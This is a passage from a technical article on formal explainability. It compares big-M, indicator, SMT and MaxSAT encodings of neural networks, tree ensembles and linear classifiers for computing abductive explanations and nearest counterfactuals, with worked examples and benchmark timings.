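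Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use such constants directly. If z always lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the neuron becomes

- y ≥ z
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- y ≤ u·a
- a ∈ {0, 1}

When a = 1, the first and third lines give y = z, and the fourth reduces to y ≤ u, which always holds. When a = 0, the second and fourth lines give y = 0, and the third excludes nothing because z is never below l. These are called big-M constraints, after the letter traditionally used for the constant. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0 it is always inactive. Such neurons, which Tjeng and colleagues call stable, need no 0/1 variable, only y = z or y = 0.

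The bounds have to be correct. If z can reach 6 but the encoder sets u = 5, the constraints y ≥ z and y ≤ 5a exclude every input with z above 5. The solver would miss a counterexample among those inputs and confirm a false guarantee.

The two encodings have the same relaxation if they use the same bounds and the solver converts the indicator constraints into linear ones. Fischetti and Jo explain that MILP solvers usually make this conversion, provided that they can find finite bounds, and that the resulting constraints are y ≤ u·a and s ≤ −l(1 − a). Since s = y − z, the second of these is y ≤ z − l(1 − a), which is the constraint Tjeng and colleagues use.

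Carvalho and colleagues give formulas for the size of a complete entailment check in both forms. For n features, K classes and H hidden neurons, they count:

| | Indicator constraints | Big-M constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Real variables | n + K + 2H | n + K + H |
| 0/1 variables | K − 1 + H | K − 1 + H |
| Constraints | n + 2K + 5H | n + 2K + 4H |

A network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each has H = 40 hidden neurons. These need 80 real variables with indicator constraints and 40 with big-M constraints, because only the indicator form has a variable s for each neuron. Both forms also need 40 binary variables for the hidden neurons. With 13 features and two classes, the indicator form has 95 real variables and 217 constraints in total, and the big-M form has 55 real variables and 177 constraints. Both have 41 binary variables in total.

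These formulas don't measure the length of the constraints. The big-M form contains each weighted sum twice, in y ≥ z and in y ≤ z − l(1 − a), unless the encoder keeps z as a separate variable. The hidden layers of this network have 13 × 20 + 20 × 20 = 660 weights, so the constraints contain 660 weight terms in the indicator form and 1,320 in the big-M form. The big-M encoding is therefore not smaller in every respect. Carvalho and colleagues found that computing explanations took similar time with both encodings.

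### Encoding "some other class wins"

With more than two classes, a MILP expresses the "or" between the rivals through a 0/1 variable qₖ for each rival k:

- qₖ = 1 → S(c, x) ≤ S(k, x), for every k ≠ c
- Σₖ qₖ ≥ 1

At least one of the variables must be 1, and the corresponding class then scores at least as high as c. Carvalho and colleagues also write this without indicator constraints. Let U be the highest score that c can reach and Lₖ the lowest score of class k. Then

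S(c, x) − S(k, x) ≤ (U − Lₖ)(1 − qₖ)

has the same effect. When qₖ = 0, the right-hand side is at least as large as any possible difference between the two scores, so the constraint excludes nothing.

The relaxation of this "or" is weak. With ten classes, the solver can set all nine variables to 1/9, which satisfies the sum while each inequality keeps eight ninths of its slack. An encoder can avoid the variables by solving one MILP per rival, as in the MaxSAT approach, but this can mean solving up to nine problems instead of one. Bounds on the scores can shorten the list of rivals. A class can be removed if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other class. In one of Tjeng and colleagues' robustness tests on digit classifiers with ten classes, this removed almost seven classes on average.

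### Why the bounds matter

For a single neuron, it is possible to say exactly how far the relaxation strays from the truth. The largest output it allows at a given z is the y at which the two upper limits, z − l(1 − a) and u·a, are equal. This happens at a = (z − l)/(u − l), so

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, this describes a triangle above the bent line of the ReLU function. If z ranges from −1 to 3, the relaxation allows an output of 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. If the encoder uses the looser bounds −100 and 100 instead, the relaxation allows 100 × 100/200 = 50 at the same point. The encoding is still exact once a is fixed at 0 or 1, but until then it barely constrains the neuron's output. These errors also carry into the next layer and compound there.

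*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows that the big-M constraints are as tight as possible for a neuron with one input, but not for a neuron with several, even when the bounds on z are exact. Its example is z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1, so that z ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the relaxation allows an output of 0.25. The inequality y ≤ 0.5x₂ holds for the neuron's actual output at every allowed input, and adding it would force the output to 0 at this point. The big-M constraints don't imply this inequality because they depend on the inputs only through z.

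The gap can become arbitrarily large. In another of their examples, a neuron adds up an even number of inputs, each between −1 and 1. When half are 1 and half are −1, the sum and the true output are both 0, but the relaxation allows an output of 5 for ten inputs and 50 for a hundred. Anderson and colleagues add each missing inequality during the search when the current solution violates it. They report that this sped up a commercial solver by orders of magnitude on robustness queries.

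### Computing the bounds

The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network layer by layer. For the lower bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the lowest value of its input and each negative weight by the highest. For 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 with inputs between 0 and 3, the lower bound is 0 − 3 − 1 = −4 and the upper bound is 6 − 0 − 1 = 5. In the first layer these bounds are exact, because the features can vary independently.

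The bounds from interval arithmetic are too wide deeper in the network. Suppose a further neuron computes y₁ − y₂ from the outputs of the two-neuron network. Since y₁ ranges from 0 to 5 and y₂ from 1 to 7, interval arithmetic gives a range of −7 to 4 for the difference. But y₁ = 5 requires x₁ = 3, while y₂ = 1 requires x₁ = 0, so no input produces a difference of 4.

A more accurate method maximises and minimises each neuron's sum over the relaxation of the layers before it, which takes two linear programs per neuron. For y₁ − y₂, this gives −6 to 1, which happens to be the exact range. The most accurate method solves two full MILPs per neuron, including the 0/1 variables of all earlier layers. Fischetti and Jo use this method with a time limit. If a MILP solver stops early, its upper limit on the true maximum is still a valid bound.

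To compute bounds, Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for neurons that could still be either active or inactive, because a tighter bound would not improve the encoding of a stable neuron. In their tests, this cut the average time for computing bounds from 7.66 to 3.44 seconds per input.

Precomputing tight bounds can make these programs much easier to solve. In 2017, Fischetti and Jo looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a digit classifier give a particular wrong answer. For a network with 70 hidden neurons, their solver solved 7% of cases to proven optimality within 300 seconds when it derived the bounds itself, and 67% with the precomputed bounds. The precomputation needed 160 optimisations, two for each of the 70 hidden and 10 output neurons, with a five-minute limit on each. The method is still current. *Conformal Mixed-Integer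 Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) uses the same big-M constraints with tight bounds as its standard form. *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* (2025) warns that these constraints can add thousands of 0/1 variables and make solving times explode for deep networks.

Neuron bounds that hold when every feature is free also hold in every entailment check, because fixing features can only shrink a neuron's range. An explainer can compute these bounds once per network and reuse them for every explanation. Carvalho and colleagues do this, and on 11 of their 12 datasets, building the encoding took longer than computing an explanation did on average.

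Recomputing the bounds for a particular check tightens them. With x₂ fixed at 1, z₁ ranges from −2 to 4, and the relaxation gives a maximum lead of −1, which is the true value. Such local bounds greatly help the robustness tests of Tjeng and colleagues because each pixel can change only slightly. In one network trained for robustness, all but about 121 of 4,804 neurons were provably stable. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead, the average solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. Local bounds help explanation queries less, because every freed feature ranges over its whole domain and fewer neurons are provably stable as the explanation shrinks.

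### Tree ensembles

The MILP form of a tree ensemble uses the threshold variables of the SAT encoding, now as numbers. For petal length in the Iris model, o₁ to o₄ are 0/1 variables, and the ordering clauses become

o₁ ≤ o₂ ≤ o₃ ≤ o₄

Each leaf has a variable between 0 and 1. With p for "petal width < 1.7", the two virginica trees, which share their tests, become

- t₃ + t₄ + t₅ = 1
- t₃ ≤ o₃ and t₄ + t₅ ≤ 1 − o₃
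- t₄ ≤ p and t₅ ≤ 1 − p
- S(virginica) = −0.41645t₃ + 0.16249t₄ + 0.72452t₅

Every test contributes two inequalities, one for the leaves on each side. The leaf variables don't have to be 0/1 variables. If petals are long and narrow, then o₃ = 0 and p = 1, so t₃ and t₅ must be 0 and the sum forces t₄ to be 1.

Separate inequalities for each leaf, such as t₄ ≤ 1 − o₃ and t₅ ≤ 1 − o₃, would also be correct, but the relaxation would be weaker. At o₃ = p = 0.5, they allow t₄ = t₅ = 0.5, which puts the flower entirely on the long-petal side. The combined inequality allows only half of the flower on that side.

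Comparing two classes needed thousands of clauses in SAT, but here it needs only one linear constraint, with the leaf values as coefficients. The encoding of an ensemble with 50 eight-leaf trees for each of two classes has 800 leaf variables, 100 sums and 1,400 inequalities for the 700 tests, plus the ordering constraints. It needs at most 700 binary variables, and fewer if trees share thresholds.

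The relaxation helps with the long sums that are difficult for SMT solvers. With petal length fixed at 1.4, it gives the exact value of versicolor's largest possible lead over setosa, −0.08159, so one linear program replaces the three cases that an SMT solver has to refute. It can also account for conflicts between trees. Suppose 50 trees add 0.1 to a rival's lead if petal length is below 3 and subtract 0.1 otherwise, while 50 others do the reverse. Adding up the best leaf of every tree gives a lead of 10. In the relaxation, a larger o₂ raises the first group's sum and lowers the second group's by the same amount, so the maximum is 0, which is the true value. Conflicts that involve several features at once are harder and require the solver to branch.

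### Queries with an objective

A MILP solver can find a nearest counterfactual in a single optimisation. If the distance is the sum of all changes, each feature gets a variable dⱼ for the size of its change:

minimise Σⱼ dⱼ subject to −dⱼ ≤ xⱼ − vⱼ ≤ dⱼ, together with the model and the condition that another class wins

At the minimum, each dⱼ equals |xⱼ − vⱼ|. To minimise the largest change instead, the program uses one variable d for all features. To minimise the number of changed features, it gives each feature a 0/1 variable hⱼ and the constraint |xⱼ − vⱼ| ≤ Rⱼhⱼ, where Rⱼ is the width of the feature's domain. The features with hⱼ = 1 then form a smallest contrastive explanation. Using straight-line distance makes the objective quadratic. Tjeng and colleagues note that this requires a different type of solver but no extra variables.

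For a tree ensemble, the distance also requires a link between the threshold variables and the actual number. If petal length x lies between 1 and 7, the link for the threshold 2.45 is

- x ≥ 2.45 − 1.45o₁
- x ≤ 7 − (4.55 + ε)o₁

where ε is a small positive number. With o₁ = 0, petal length is between 2.45 and 7. With o₁ = 1, it is between 1 and 2.45 − ε. The nearest counterfactual for the setosa flower then comes out at a petal length of 2.45 and a distance of 1.05.

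Further conditions are easy to add. For example, the constraint xⱼ ≥ vⱼ ensures that a loan applicant's age never decreases. Fischetti and Jo added dⱼ ≤ 0.2 to limit the change of every pixel to 0.2. They also point out that any input satisfying the feature bounds extends to a complete solution of the network's constraints, because the input determines every neuron's value. A fast search without guarantees can therefore supply a first counterfactual, which the MILP solver can improve or prove to be the nearest.

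A plain SAT or SMT solver only determines whether constraints can be satisfied, so finding the nearest counterfactual requires a search over distances. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) uses an SMT solver to check whether a counterfactual exists within a distance δ, and halves the remaining interval after each check. If the interval starts at length 1, ten checks narrow it to less than 0.001. The search returns an approximately nearest counterfactual and a distance below which none exists.

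A search over distances can be useful even with a MILP solver. In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) begin with a very small distance, increase it exponentially until they find a counterfactual, and then search the last interval more finely. The early queries are easy because small distances limit the input ranges, which gives tight neuron bounds. A single optimisation over the whole domain must use the widest bounds from the start.

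An objective can also widen an explanation from exact values to ranges. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* found the ranges by moving a limit in small steps and running an entailment check after each one. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, replace the steps with one optimisation per limit. To find how far a feature can fall, they look for the highest value below the current one at which the prediction can change.

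For example, the slanted classifier predicts "positive" if x₁ + x₂ > 0.9, and the input (0.6, 0.45) needs both features in its explanation. With x₂ = 0.45, the prediction changes when x₁ falls to 0.45, so x₁ can range from just above 0.45 to 1. If x₁ is given this whole range, x₂ cannot go below 0.45. Rocha Filho and colleagues therefore propose a second method that first widens each range only part of the way and then extends the ranges as far as possible. If the first step goes halfway, the lower limits become about 0.4875 for x₁ and 0.4125 for x₂. The largest average gain in coverage in their tests was 72.6%, for neural networks on a dataset of glass samples, but this was an increase from 1.46 to 2.52 recorded samples per explanation. On several other datasets the gain was zero.

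Finding a smallest abductive explanation still requires the hitting-set loop, because the explanation must have no counterexample and a MILP can only encode that a solution exists.

### Optimising with SMT and MaxSAT solvers

Optimisation modulo theories (OMT) adds an objective to SMT. A typical OMT solver finds a solution, uses simplex to improve the objective as far as the current choice of true inequalities allows, and then requires the next solution to be better. When no better solution exists, the last one is optimal. OMT removes the need for a hand-written search over distances, and the solver can keep the exact fractions and strict inequalities of SMT. But the solver must finish by proving that no closer counterfactual exists, and without a relaxation it has to do so case by case.

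MaxSAT solvers need a finite number of costs, which tree ensembles provide. For the setosa flower, with a petal length of 1.4, four soft clauses can represent the cost of longer petals:

| Soft clause | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| o₁ | petal length < 2.45 | 1.05 |
| o₂ | petal length < 3 | 0.55 |
| o₃ | petal length < 4.75 | 1.75 |
| o₄ | petal length < 4.85 | 0.10 |

A flower with petals of 3 cm violates the first two clauses, whose weights add up to 1.05 + 0.55 = 1.6, exactly its distance from 1.4. Soft clauses can therefore measure distance, but the MaxSAT encoding of Ignatiev and colleagues already uses the objective to compare two classes. If the objective measures distance instead, the comparison has to go back into the hard clauses, which requires adders or decision diagrams. A MILP can express both, with the comparison as a constraint and the distance as the objective.

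### Strict inequalities

MILP solvers accept "≤", "≥" and "=", but not "<", because a minimum under strict constraints may not exist. For example, the virginica flower's petal length x must fall from 5.0 to below 4.75 to change the prediction, so there is no smallest sufficient change. An SMT solver handles the strict inequality with a symbolic δ, but a MILP needs a numeric value ε and the constraint x ≤ 4.75 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the solver returns a petal length of 4.74 and a distance of 0.26.

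Comparisons between classes need a margin for the same reason. With the constraint S(k, x) ≥ S(c, x), a solver that minimises distance will often stop at an exact tie, where the deployed program may still output c. The constraint S(k, x) ≥ S(c, x) + ε prevents this. Fischetti and Jo used a much larger margin, requiring the wrong digit's score to be at least 20% higher than every other score. Rocha Filho and colleagues applied the margin after solving, by moving each limit of a range back by ε towards the original value.

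The margin should depend on the query. For a counterfactual, it ensures that the class really changes. At worst, the distance is slightly longer or, occasionally, a counterfactual is missed. In an entailment check, the same margin would be dangerous, because the solver would miss counterexamples inside the gap and might confirm a false guarantee. For these checks, the encoder should include the boundary on both sides, just as it counts ties as counterexamples. A margin can be harmless in both cases if the data are coarse enough. When petal lengths are recorded in tenths of a centimetre, no flower lies between 4.7 and 4.75, so any ε up to 0.05 excludes nothing. The margin must also be larger than the solver's tolerance for violated constraints, or it has no effect.

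## Logistic and other linear models

A linear classifier computes a score, s(x) = w·x + b, and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. Linear support vector classifiers work this way, and so does logistic regression, because its sigmoid doesn't affect the decision. Naive Bayes classifiers multiply one probability per feature, and they become linear when logarithms turn the products into sums. If the features can vary independently, subtraction is enough to find an abductive explanation for any of these models, so no solver is needed.

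### Explanations by sorting

A free feature does the most damage to a positive prediction at one end of its range. This is the lower end, lⱼ, if its weight is positive and the upper end, uⱼ, if its weight is negative. Moving there lowers the score by

dⱼ = wⱼ(vⱼ − lⱼ) if wⱼ ≥ 0, and dⱼ = wⱼ(vⱼ − uⱼ) if wⱼ < 0

Independent features can all take their worst values at once. With the features in X fixed, the lowest possible score is therefore

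s(v) − Σ dⱼ, summed over the features j outside X

and X guarantees the prediction exactly when this number is above zero. Negative predictions work the same way with the signs reversed.

For example, let s(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.5, with every feature between 0 and 1. The input (1, 0, 1) scores 3.5.

| Feature | Weight | Value | Worst value | Drop dⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
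| x₂ | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The drops of the free features must add up to less than 3.5. Freeing x₂ and x₃ can lower the score by 3, to 0.5, so {x₁} is an explanation. Freeing x₁ can also lower the score by 3, and then neither of the others can be free, so {x₂, x₃} is the only other explanation.

The deletion procedure needs only one subtraction and one comparison per feature here. Trying the features in ascending order of their drops gives a smallest explanation, because the k features with the smallest drops have the lowest total drop of any k features. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) proved this for classifiers with two classes in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*. Sorting takes most of the time, on the order of m log m for m features. For tree ensembles and neural networks, finding a smallest explanation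 requires the hitting-set loop.

Their method also covers categorical features, for which the drop is the difference between the contributions of the actual category and the worst one. In one example, a naive Bayes classifier predicts a listener's age group from whether they like each of four radio stations. A listener who likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4 gets a score of 2.56 for "young", and the drops are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49. Station 3 has a drop of zero because liking it already counts against "young". Freeing stations 3 and 4 can lower the score by at most 2.49, which is just under 2.56, so stations 1 and 2 explain the prediction.

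For real-valued features, an explanation covers more than the input's exact values. The earlier classifier predicts "positive" if x₁ + x₂ > 0.9, and explaining its prediction at (0.6, 0.45) requires both features. Raising either feature raises the score, so the prediction is guaranteed to stay positive whenever x₁ ≥ 0.6 and x₂ ≥ 0.45.

### Why the weights alone are not an explanation

The feature with the largest weight in a linear model is not always the most important one for a prediction, though people often assume it is. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with the score −0.8x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.05 and features between 0 and 1. The input (0.0526, 0.3) scores about 0.608. Moving x₂ to its worst value lowers the score by only 0.6, because x₂ is already fairly close to that value. Moving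 x₁ to its worst value lowers the score by about 0.758, which is more than the score itself. The only explanation is therefore {x₁}, the feature with the smaller weight.

Explanations of linear models can be long because they must guarantee the outcome even when every feature they leave out takes its worst value at once, however unlikely that is. On a sonar dataset with 60 features, the explanations that Rocha Filho and colleagues computed averaged between 50 and 57 features, depending on the outcome.

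*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) considers explanations that need only hold for most inputs. It shows that even at a probability of 0.999999, an explanation can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest exact one. Suppose a model has 1,000 yes/no features, each with weight 1, and predicts "positive" if at least 400 are "yes". For an input where all 1,000 are "yes", an exact explanation needs 400 features. But if each feature were independently "yes" or "no" with equal probability, fewer than one input in a billion would be negative, so a probabilistic explanation can contain no features. Such an explanation depends on the assumed distribution of inputs, and a single counterexample does not refute it.

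### Listing all explanations

A linear classifier can have a huge number of explanations for one input. Marques-Silva and colleagues list them by going through the features in descending order of their drops and branching on whether to fix or free each one. A branch ends with an explanation as soon as the fixed features guarantee the prediction. The search abandons a branch if fixing all the remaining features would not guarantee the prediction, so every branch it explores leads to an explanation.

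On the input (1, 0, 1), fixing x₁ is enough, which gives {x₁}. If x₁ is free, the search must fix both x₂ and x₃, which gives {x₂, x₃}. Every set found this way is minimal. The feature fixed last has the smallest drop in the set, and the set was insufficient without it, so removing any other single feature would also make the set insufficient.

The method was tested on naive Bayes classifiers for 37 datasets, with 94,174 inputs in total and a limit of one million explanations per input. The average input had about 29,200 explanations, and some reached the limit. Listing an input's explanations took 0.23 seconds on average and never more than 12 seconds.

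### The Boolean route

The same experiments show that explaining a classifier becomes much harder when a program first translates it into Boolean logic. Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their method with STEP, which compiles a naive Bayes classifier into a decision diagram and reads the explanations off it. STEP accepts only yes/no features, so the researchers split the categorical features and retrained the classifiers. With two hours and 32 GB of memory, STEP compiled 9 of the 37 classifiers, ran out of memory on 19 and ran out of time on 9. Successful compilations took up to 4,300 seconds. Even excluding compilation, STEP took 4 to 20 times as long as the sorting method to list the explanations.

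An entailment check needs only the lowest score compatible with the fixed values, which is a sum when the features are independent. A decision diagram instead represents the classifier's answer on every input, which can take exponential space for a weighted inequality. A SAT encoding with binary adders would avoid the exponential growth, but the solver would still have to search for a number that can be computed in one pass over the features. If several real-valued features have non-zero weights, a Boolean encoding also generally has to approximate their values on a grid.

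Compilation produces one diagram that works for every input, but this saves little time because sorting takes well under a millisecond per explanation.

### Constraints that link features

The sorting method assumes that every free feature can reach its worst value regardless of the others. Real data often rule this out. In a credit dataset, for example, the most recent bill can't exceed the highest bill of the last six months.

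Suppose the three-feature example also has the constraint x₃ ≤ x₁. Fixing x₃ at 1 then forces x₁ to be 1, so the score can't fall below 3 − 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and {x₃} alone guarantees the prediction. The explanations are {x₁} and {x₃}. The sorting method would still return {x₂, x₃} as one of its explanations, which guarantees the prediction but includes x₂ unnecessarily.

With linear constraints between real-valued features, the lowest score is the solution of a linear program:

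minimise w·x + b subject to xⱼ = vⱼ for all j ∈ X, the feature ranges and the linking constraints

This program has no 0/1 variables, so each check takes polynomial time. An SMT solver can answer the same query with exact fractions, and is the more natural choice for logical rules such as "an applicant with no history of overdue payments has zero months overdue". A MILP can also express such rules, using 0/1 variables. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes mathematical programming as a principled way to impose such constraints.

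Constraints between features make smallest explanations harder to find because the effect of freeing one feature can depend on which others are free. Under the constraint x₃ ≤ x₁, freeing x₁ does not lower the minimum score while x₃ is fixed at 1, but lowers it by 3 if x₃ is also free. The explainer therefore can no longer sort features by a fixed drop and needs the hitting-set loop again.

### Reject options and more than two classes

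Some classifiers have a reject option, which passes a case to a human when the score is too close to the decision boundary. The option uses two thresholds, t₋ and t₊. The model predicts "positive" above t₊ and "negative" below t₋, and it rejects everything in between. Explaining a positive or negative prediction works as before, with t₊ or t₋ in place of zero. Explaining a rejection requires a guarantee that the score stays between t₋ and t₊.

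Each feature now has two numbers, the drop dⱼ and the largest possible rise rⱼ. The three-feature model with thresholds −1 and 1 scores 0 on the input (0.5, 0.5, 0).

| Feature | Largest rise rⱼ | Largest drop dⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 |

The free features may have a total rise of at most 1 and a total drop of at most 1. Either x₂ or x₃ can be free, but not both, so the explanations are {x₁, x₃} and {x₁, x₂}.

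Finding one explanation by deletion still needs no solver, since each check compares two sums with two limits. Finding a smallest one is harder because the order by rise may contradict the order by drop. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, use an integer program with one 0/1 variable zⱼ per feature, which is 1 if the explanation includes the feature. It is equivalent to

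minimise Σⱼ zⱼ subject to

- Σⱼ rⱼ(1 − zⱼ) ≤ t₊ − s(v)
- Σⱼ dⱼ(1 − zⱼ) ≤ s(v) − t₋

This single program can replace the hitting-set loop because the worst case over all inputs is a sum with known terms.

Fernandes and Rocha tested the method on logistic models for ten datasets, using sorting for accepted inputs and the integer program for rejected ones. They compared it with the earlier method of Rocha Filho and colleagues, which writes the classifier in linear real arithmetic and runs the deletion procedure with a linear-programming solver, so its explanations are not always the smallest. The average times per explanation, in milliseconds, include:

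| Dataset | Features | Accepted: sorting | Accepted: linear programs | Rejected: integer program | Rejected: linear programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 4 | 1.38 | 168 | 1.47 | 237 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 1.60 | 782 | 1.80 | 1,427 |
| Sonar | 60 | 3.44 | 2,700 | 4.96 | 4,572 |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 784 | 23.24 | 67,574 | 167.26 | 64,727 |

Solving the integer program is NP-hard in general but easy at this size. The gap in running time probably overstates the difference between the formulations. A rejected banknote takes at most eight linear programs with four variables each, at about 30 milliseconds per program, while an integer program with the same number of variables took 1.47 milliseconds. Much of the gap must therefore come from how the two implementations call their solvers. The linear programs are also unnecessary when the features are independent, because the two sums give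 the same answers. The last figure for rejected digits is based on only three images, because the model rejected 7.32% of 41.

With more than two classes, each class has its own linear score, so the difference between the predicted class's score and any other class's score is also linear. The deletion procedure tracks the worst-case value of each difference and frees a feature only if all of them stay positive. For ten classes and 784 features, this takes at most 7,056 subtractions. Finding a smallest explanation with ten classes suits an integer program with nine constraints, one for each class other than the predicted one.

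### Actions with costs

The nearest counterfactual of a linear model can also be easy to find. If all features are real-valued and independent and the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, changing the feature with the largest absolute weight first is best. For the input (1, 0, 1), moving x₁ to 0 lowers the score by 3, and raising x₂ by 0.25 lowers it by the remaining 0.5. The result is (0, 0.25, 1), at a distance of 1.25.

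This approach fails when changes are all-or-nothing. Suppose a loan applicant needs 5 more points and can choose among three actions, which add 4 points at a cost of 2, 5 points at a cost of 3, and 1 point at a cost of 2. The first action adds the most points per unit of cost but leaves the applicant 1 point short. Adding the third action, the cheapest way to close the gap, brings the total cost to 4, while the second action alone is enough and costs 3.

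An integer program handles such choices directly. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, give every changeable feature j a list of allowed changes aⱼₖ, each with a cost cⱼₖ and a 0/1 variable qⱼₖ. The change aⱼ₀ = 0 leaves the feature as it is and costs nothing. In this notation, their program is

minimise Σⱼ Σₖ cⱼₖqⱼₖ subject to

- Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼaⱼₖqⱼₖ ≥ −s(v)
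- Σₖ qⱼₖ = 1 for every changeable feature j

The program contains a precomputed cost for each change, so the cost function doesn't have to be linear. For example, raising an income from the 90th to the 95th percentile can have a higher cost than raising it from the 50th to the 55th. Further constraints can prevent the solver from choosing two categories of the same feature. If the program has no solution, no combination of the allowed changes would reverse the decision. For real-valued features, the allowed changes lie on a grid, and a coarse grid may miss a lower-cost change.

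Ustun and colleagues tested the program on logistic models for three credit datasets. The commercial solver CPLEX found an optimal set of changes, or proved that none existed, in less than 0.1 seconds per person. On a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers with 16 features, they trained models with increasingly strong penalties on non-zero weights. The error rate barely changed, but under the stronger penalties some people could not reverse the decision. Much of this was due to a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted, which nobody can change. Among those who could reverse the decision, the median person had to move at least one feature by 20 percentiles under the weakest penalty and by 39 under the strongest.

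### SMT and integer programming on the same models

Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, present a general method called MACE, which finds counterfactuals with an SMT solver. It starts from the classifier written as a short program with assignments, "if" statements and loops of fixed length. MACE unrolls the loops and turns every path through the program into an "and" of its conditions and assignments. The formula for the classifier is the "or" of all paths. A logistic model has just two:

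(z = w·x + b ∧ z ≥ 0 ∧ y = 1) ∨ (z = w·x + b ∧ z < 0 ∧ y = 0)

A program with many "if" statements in a row can have exponentially many paths, so for a neural network, Karimi and colleagues show a more compact formula that joins one short condition per instruction.

MACE translates the distance function in the same way. The distance can be the number of changed features, the sum of the changes, the largest change, or a combination of these. Other formulas keep categories valid, prevent age from decreasing, or require a counterfactual to differ from the previous ones. The binary search over distances described earlier takes 17 solver calls to reach an accuracy of 0.00001.

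Karimi and colleagues compared MACE, run with the solver Z3, with the integer program of Ustun and colleagues on logistic models for three datasets. For each dataset they explained 500 unfavourable decisions. The table gives average times in seconds, with MACE set to an accuracy of 0.00001.

| Dataset | Distance | MACE | Integer program | Integer program returned a valid input | Average reduction in distance with MACE |
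|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | sum of changes | 6.60 | 2.05 | 18% | 5% |
| Adult | largest change | 13.32 | 1.86 | 0.4% | 91% |
| Credit | sum of changes | 25.10 | 0.72 | 100% | 42% |
| Credit | largest change | 16.21 | 0.66 | 100% | 71% |
| COMPAS | sum of changes | 0.72 | 0.07 | 100% | 10% |
| COMPAS | largest change | 0.77 | 0.06 | 100% | 38% |

The integer program was faster in every case, by a factor of about 35 on the Credit dataset when distance was the sum of changes. MACE always returned a valid input and found closer ones. Both methods are exact, so their nearest counterfactuals could differ in distance only if they solved different problems. The published code for the integer program allowed one feature to have several categories at once and did not support ordered categories. Karimi and colleagues repaired its answers afterwards by rounding and by picking the strongest category.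 The low success rate on Adult, which has many categorical features, therefore reflects missing constraints that an integer program could include. The 91% figure is also based on only two of the 500 people (0.4%).

No study appears to compare SAT, SMT and mixed-integer encodings on the same logistic models. The 2026 experiments of Fernandes and Rocha involve only sorting, linear programs and integer programs, apart from the sampling-based tool Anchor. Mohammadi and colleagues compared SMT with mixed-integer programming under more equal conditions, but for ReLU networks.

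## Tree ensembles: the encodings compared

Sorting and subtracting are enough to explain a linear model because each feature adds a separate term to the score. In a tree ensemble the features interact, and a comparably fast method probably doesn't exist, because Izza and Marques-Silva proved that recognising an abductive explanation of a random forest is Dᴾ-complete.

Explaining a forest is difficult because an explanation can depend on several trees together. In their construction, the formula (a ∧ b) ∨ (¬a ∧ c) becomes three trees. Tree 1 votes 1 if a and b are true, tree 2 votes 1 if a is false and c is true, and tree 3 always votes 1. The majority wins, so the forest predicts 1 exactly when the formula is true. When a, b and c are all true, one explanation is {a, b}, which fixes the vote of tree 1. Another is {b, c}, which fixes neither tree 1 nor tree 2. It still guarantees the prediction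 because tree 1 votes 1 if a is true and tree 2 votes 1 if a is false, but an explainer that looks at one tree at a time can't find this guarantee.

In 2026, Izza and colleagues extended the result to boosted trees and to forests with weighted votes. Any majority-vote forest can be rewritten as a boosted-tree model by copying each tree once per class and setting each leaf to 1 if it votes for that class and 0 otherwise. A method that was fast on every boosted-tree model would therefore be fast on every majority-vote forest. They also proved that recognising a contrastive explanation of a majority-vote forest is Dᴾ-complete.

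Izza and colleagues describe a fast partial check, a 2023 method by Audemard and colleagues, that finds the worst leaf each tree can still reach and adds up the leaf values. If the predicted class still wins, the feature under test can be dropped. The resulting explanation still guarantees the prediction, but it may contain unnecessary features, because the worst leaves of different trees may require contradictory inputs. In the three-tree forest, this check would reject {b, c}. The method works best as a first pass before an exact solver. It typically saved a few seconds, and more on large two-class datasets with thousands of yes/no features.

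### Boosted trees: SMT against MaxSAT

The main comparison of encodings for boosted trees dates from 2022. Ignatiev and colleagues trained XGBoost models on 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features, using 50 trees per class and a maximum depth of 3 or 4. They explained up to 200 inputs per dataset, 3,665 in total, with no time limit. They solved the SMT encoding with Z3 and the MaxSAT encoding with RC2, using the RC2 improvements described earlier. Both explainers returned the same explanations.

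MaxSAT took 3.2 seconds per explanation on average and 42 seconds at worst, compared with 16.7 seconds and 1,482 seconds for SMT. The table gives times in seconds for seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | SMT assertions | MaxSAT clauses | SMT average (worst) | MaxSAT average (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
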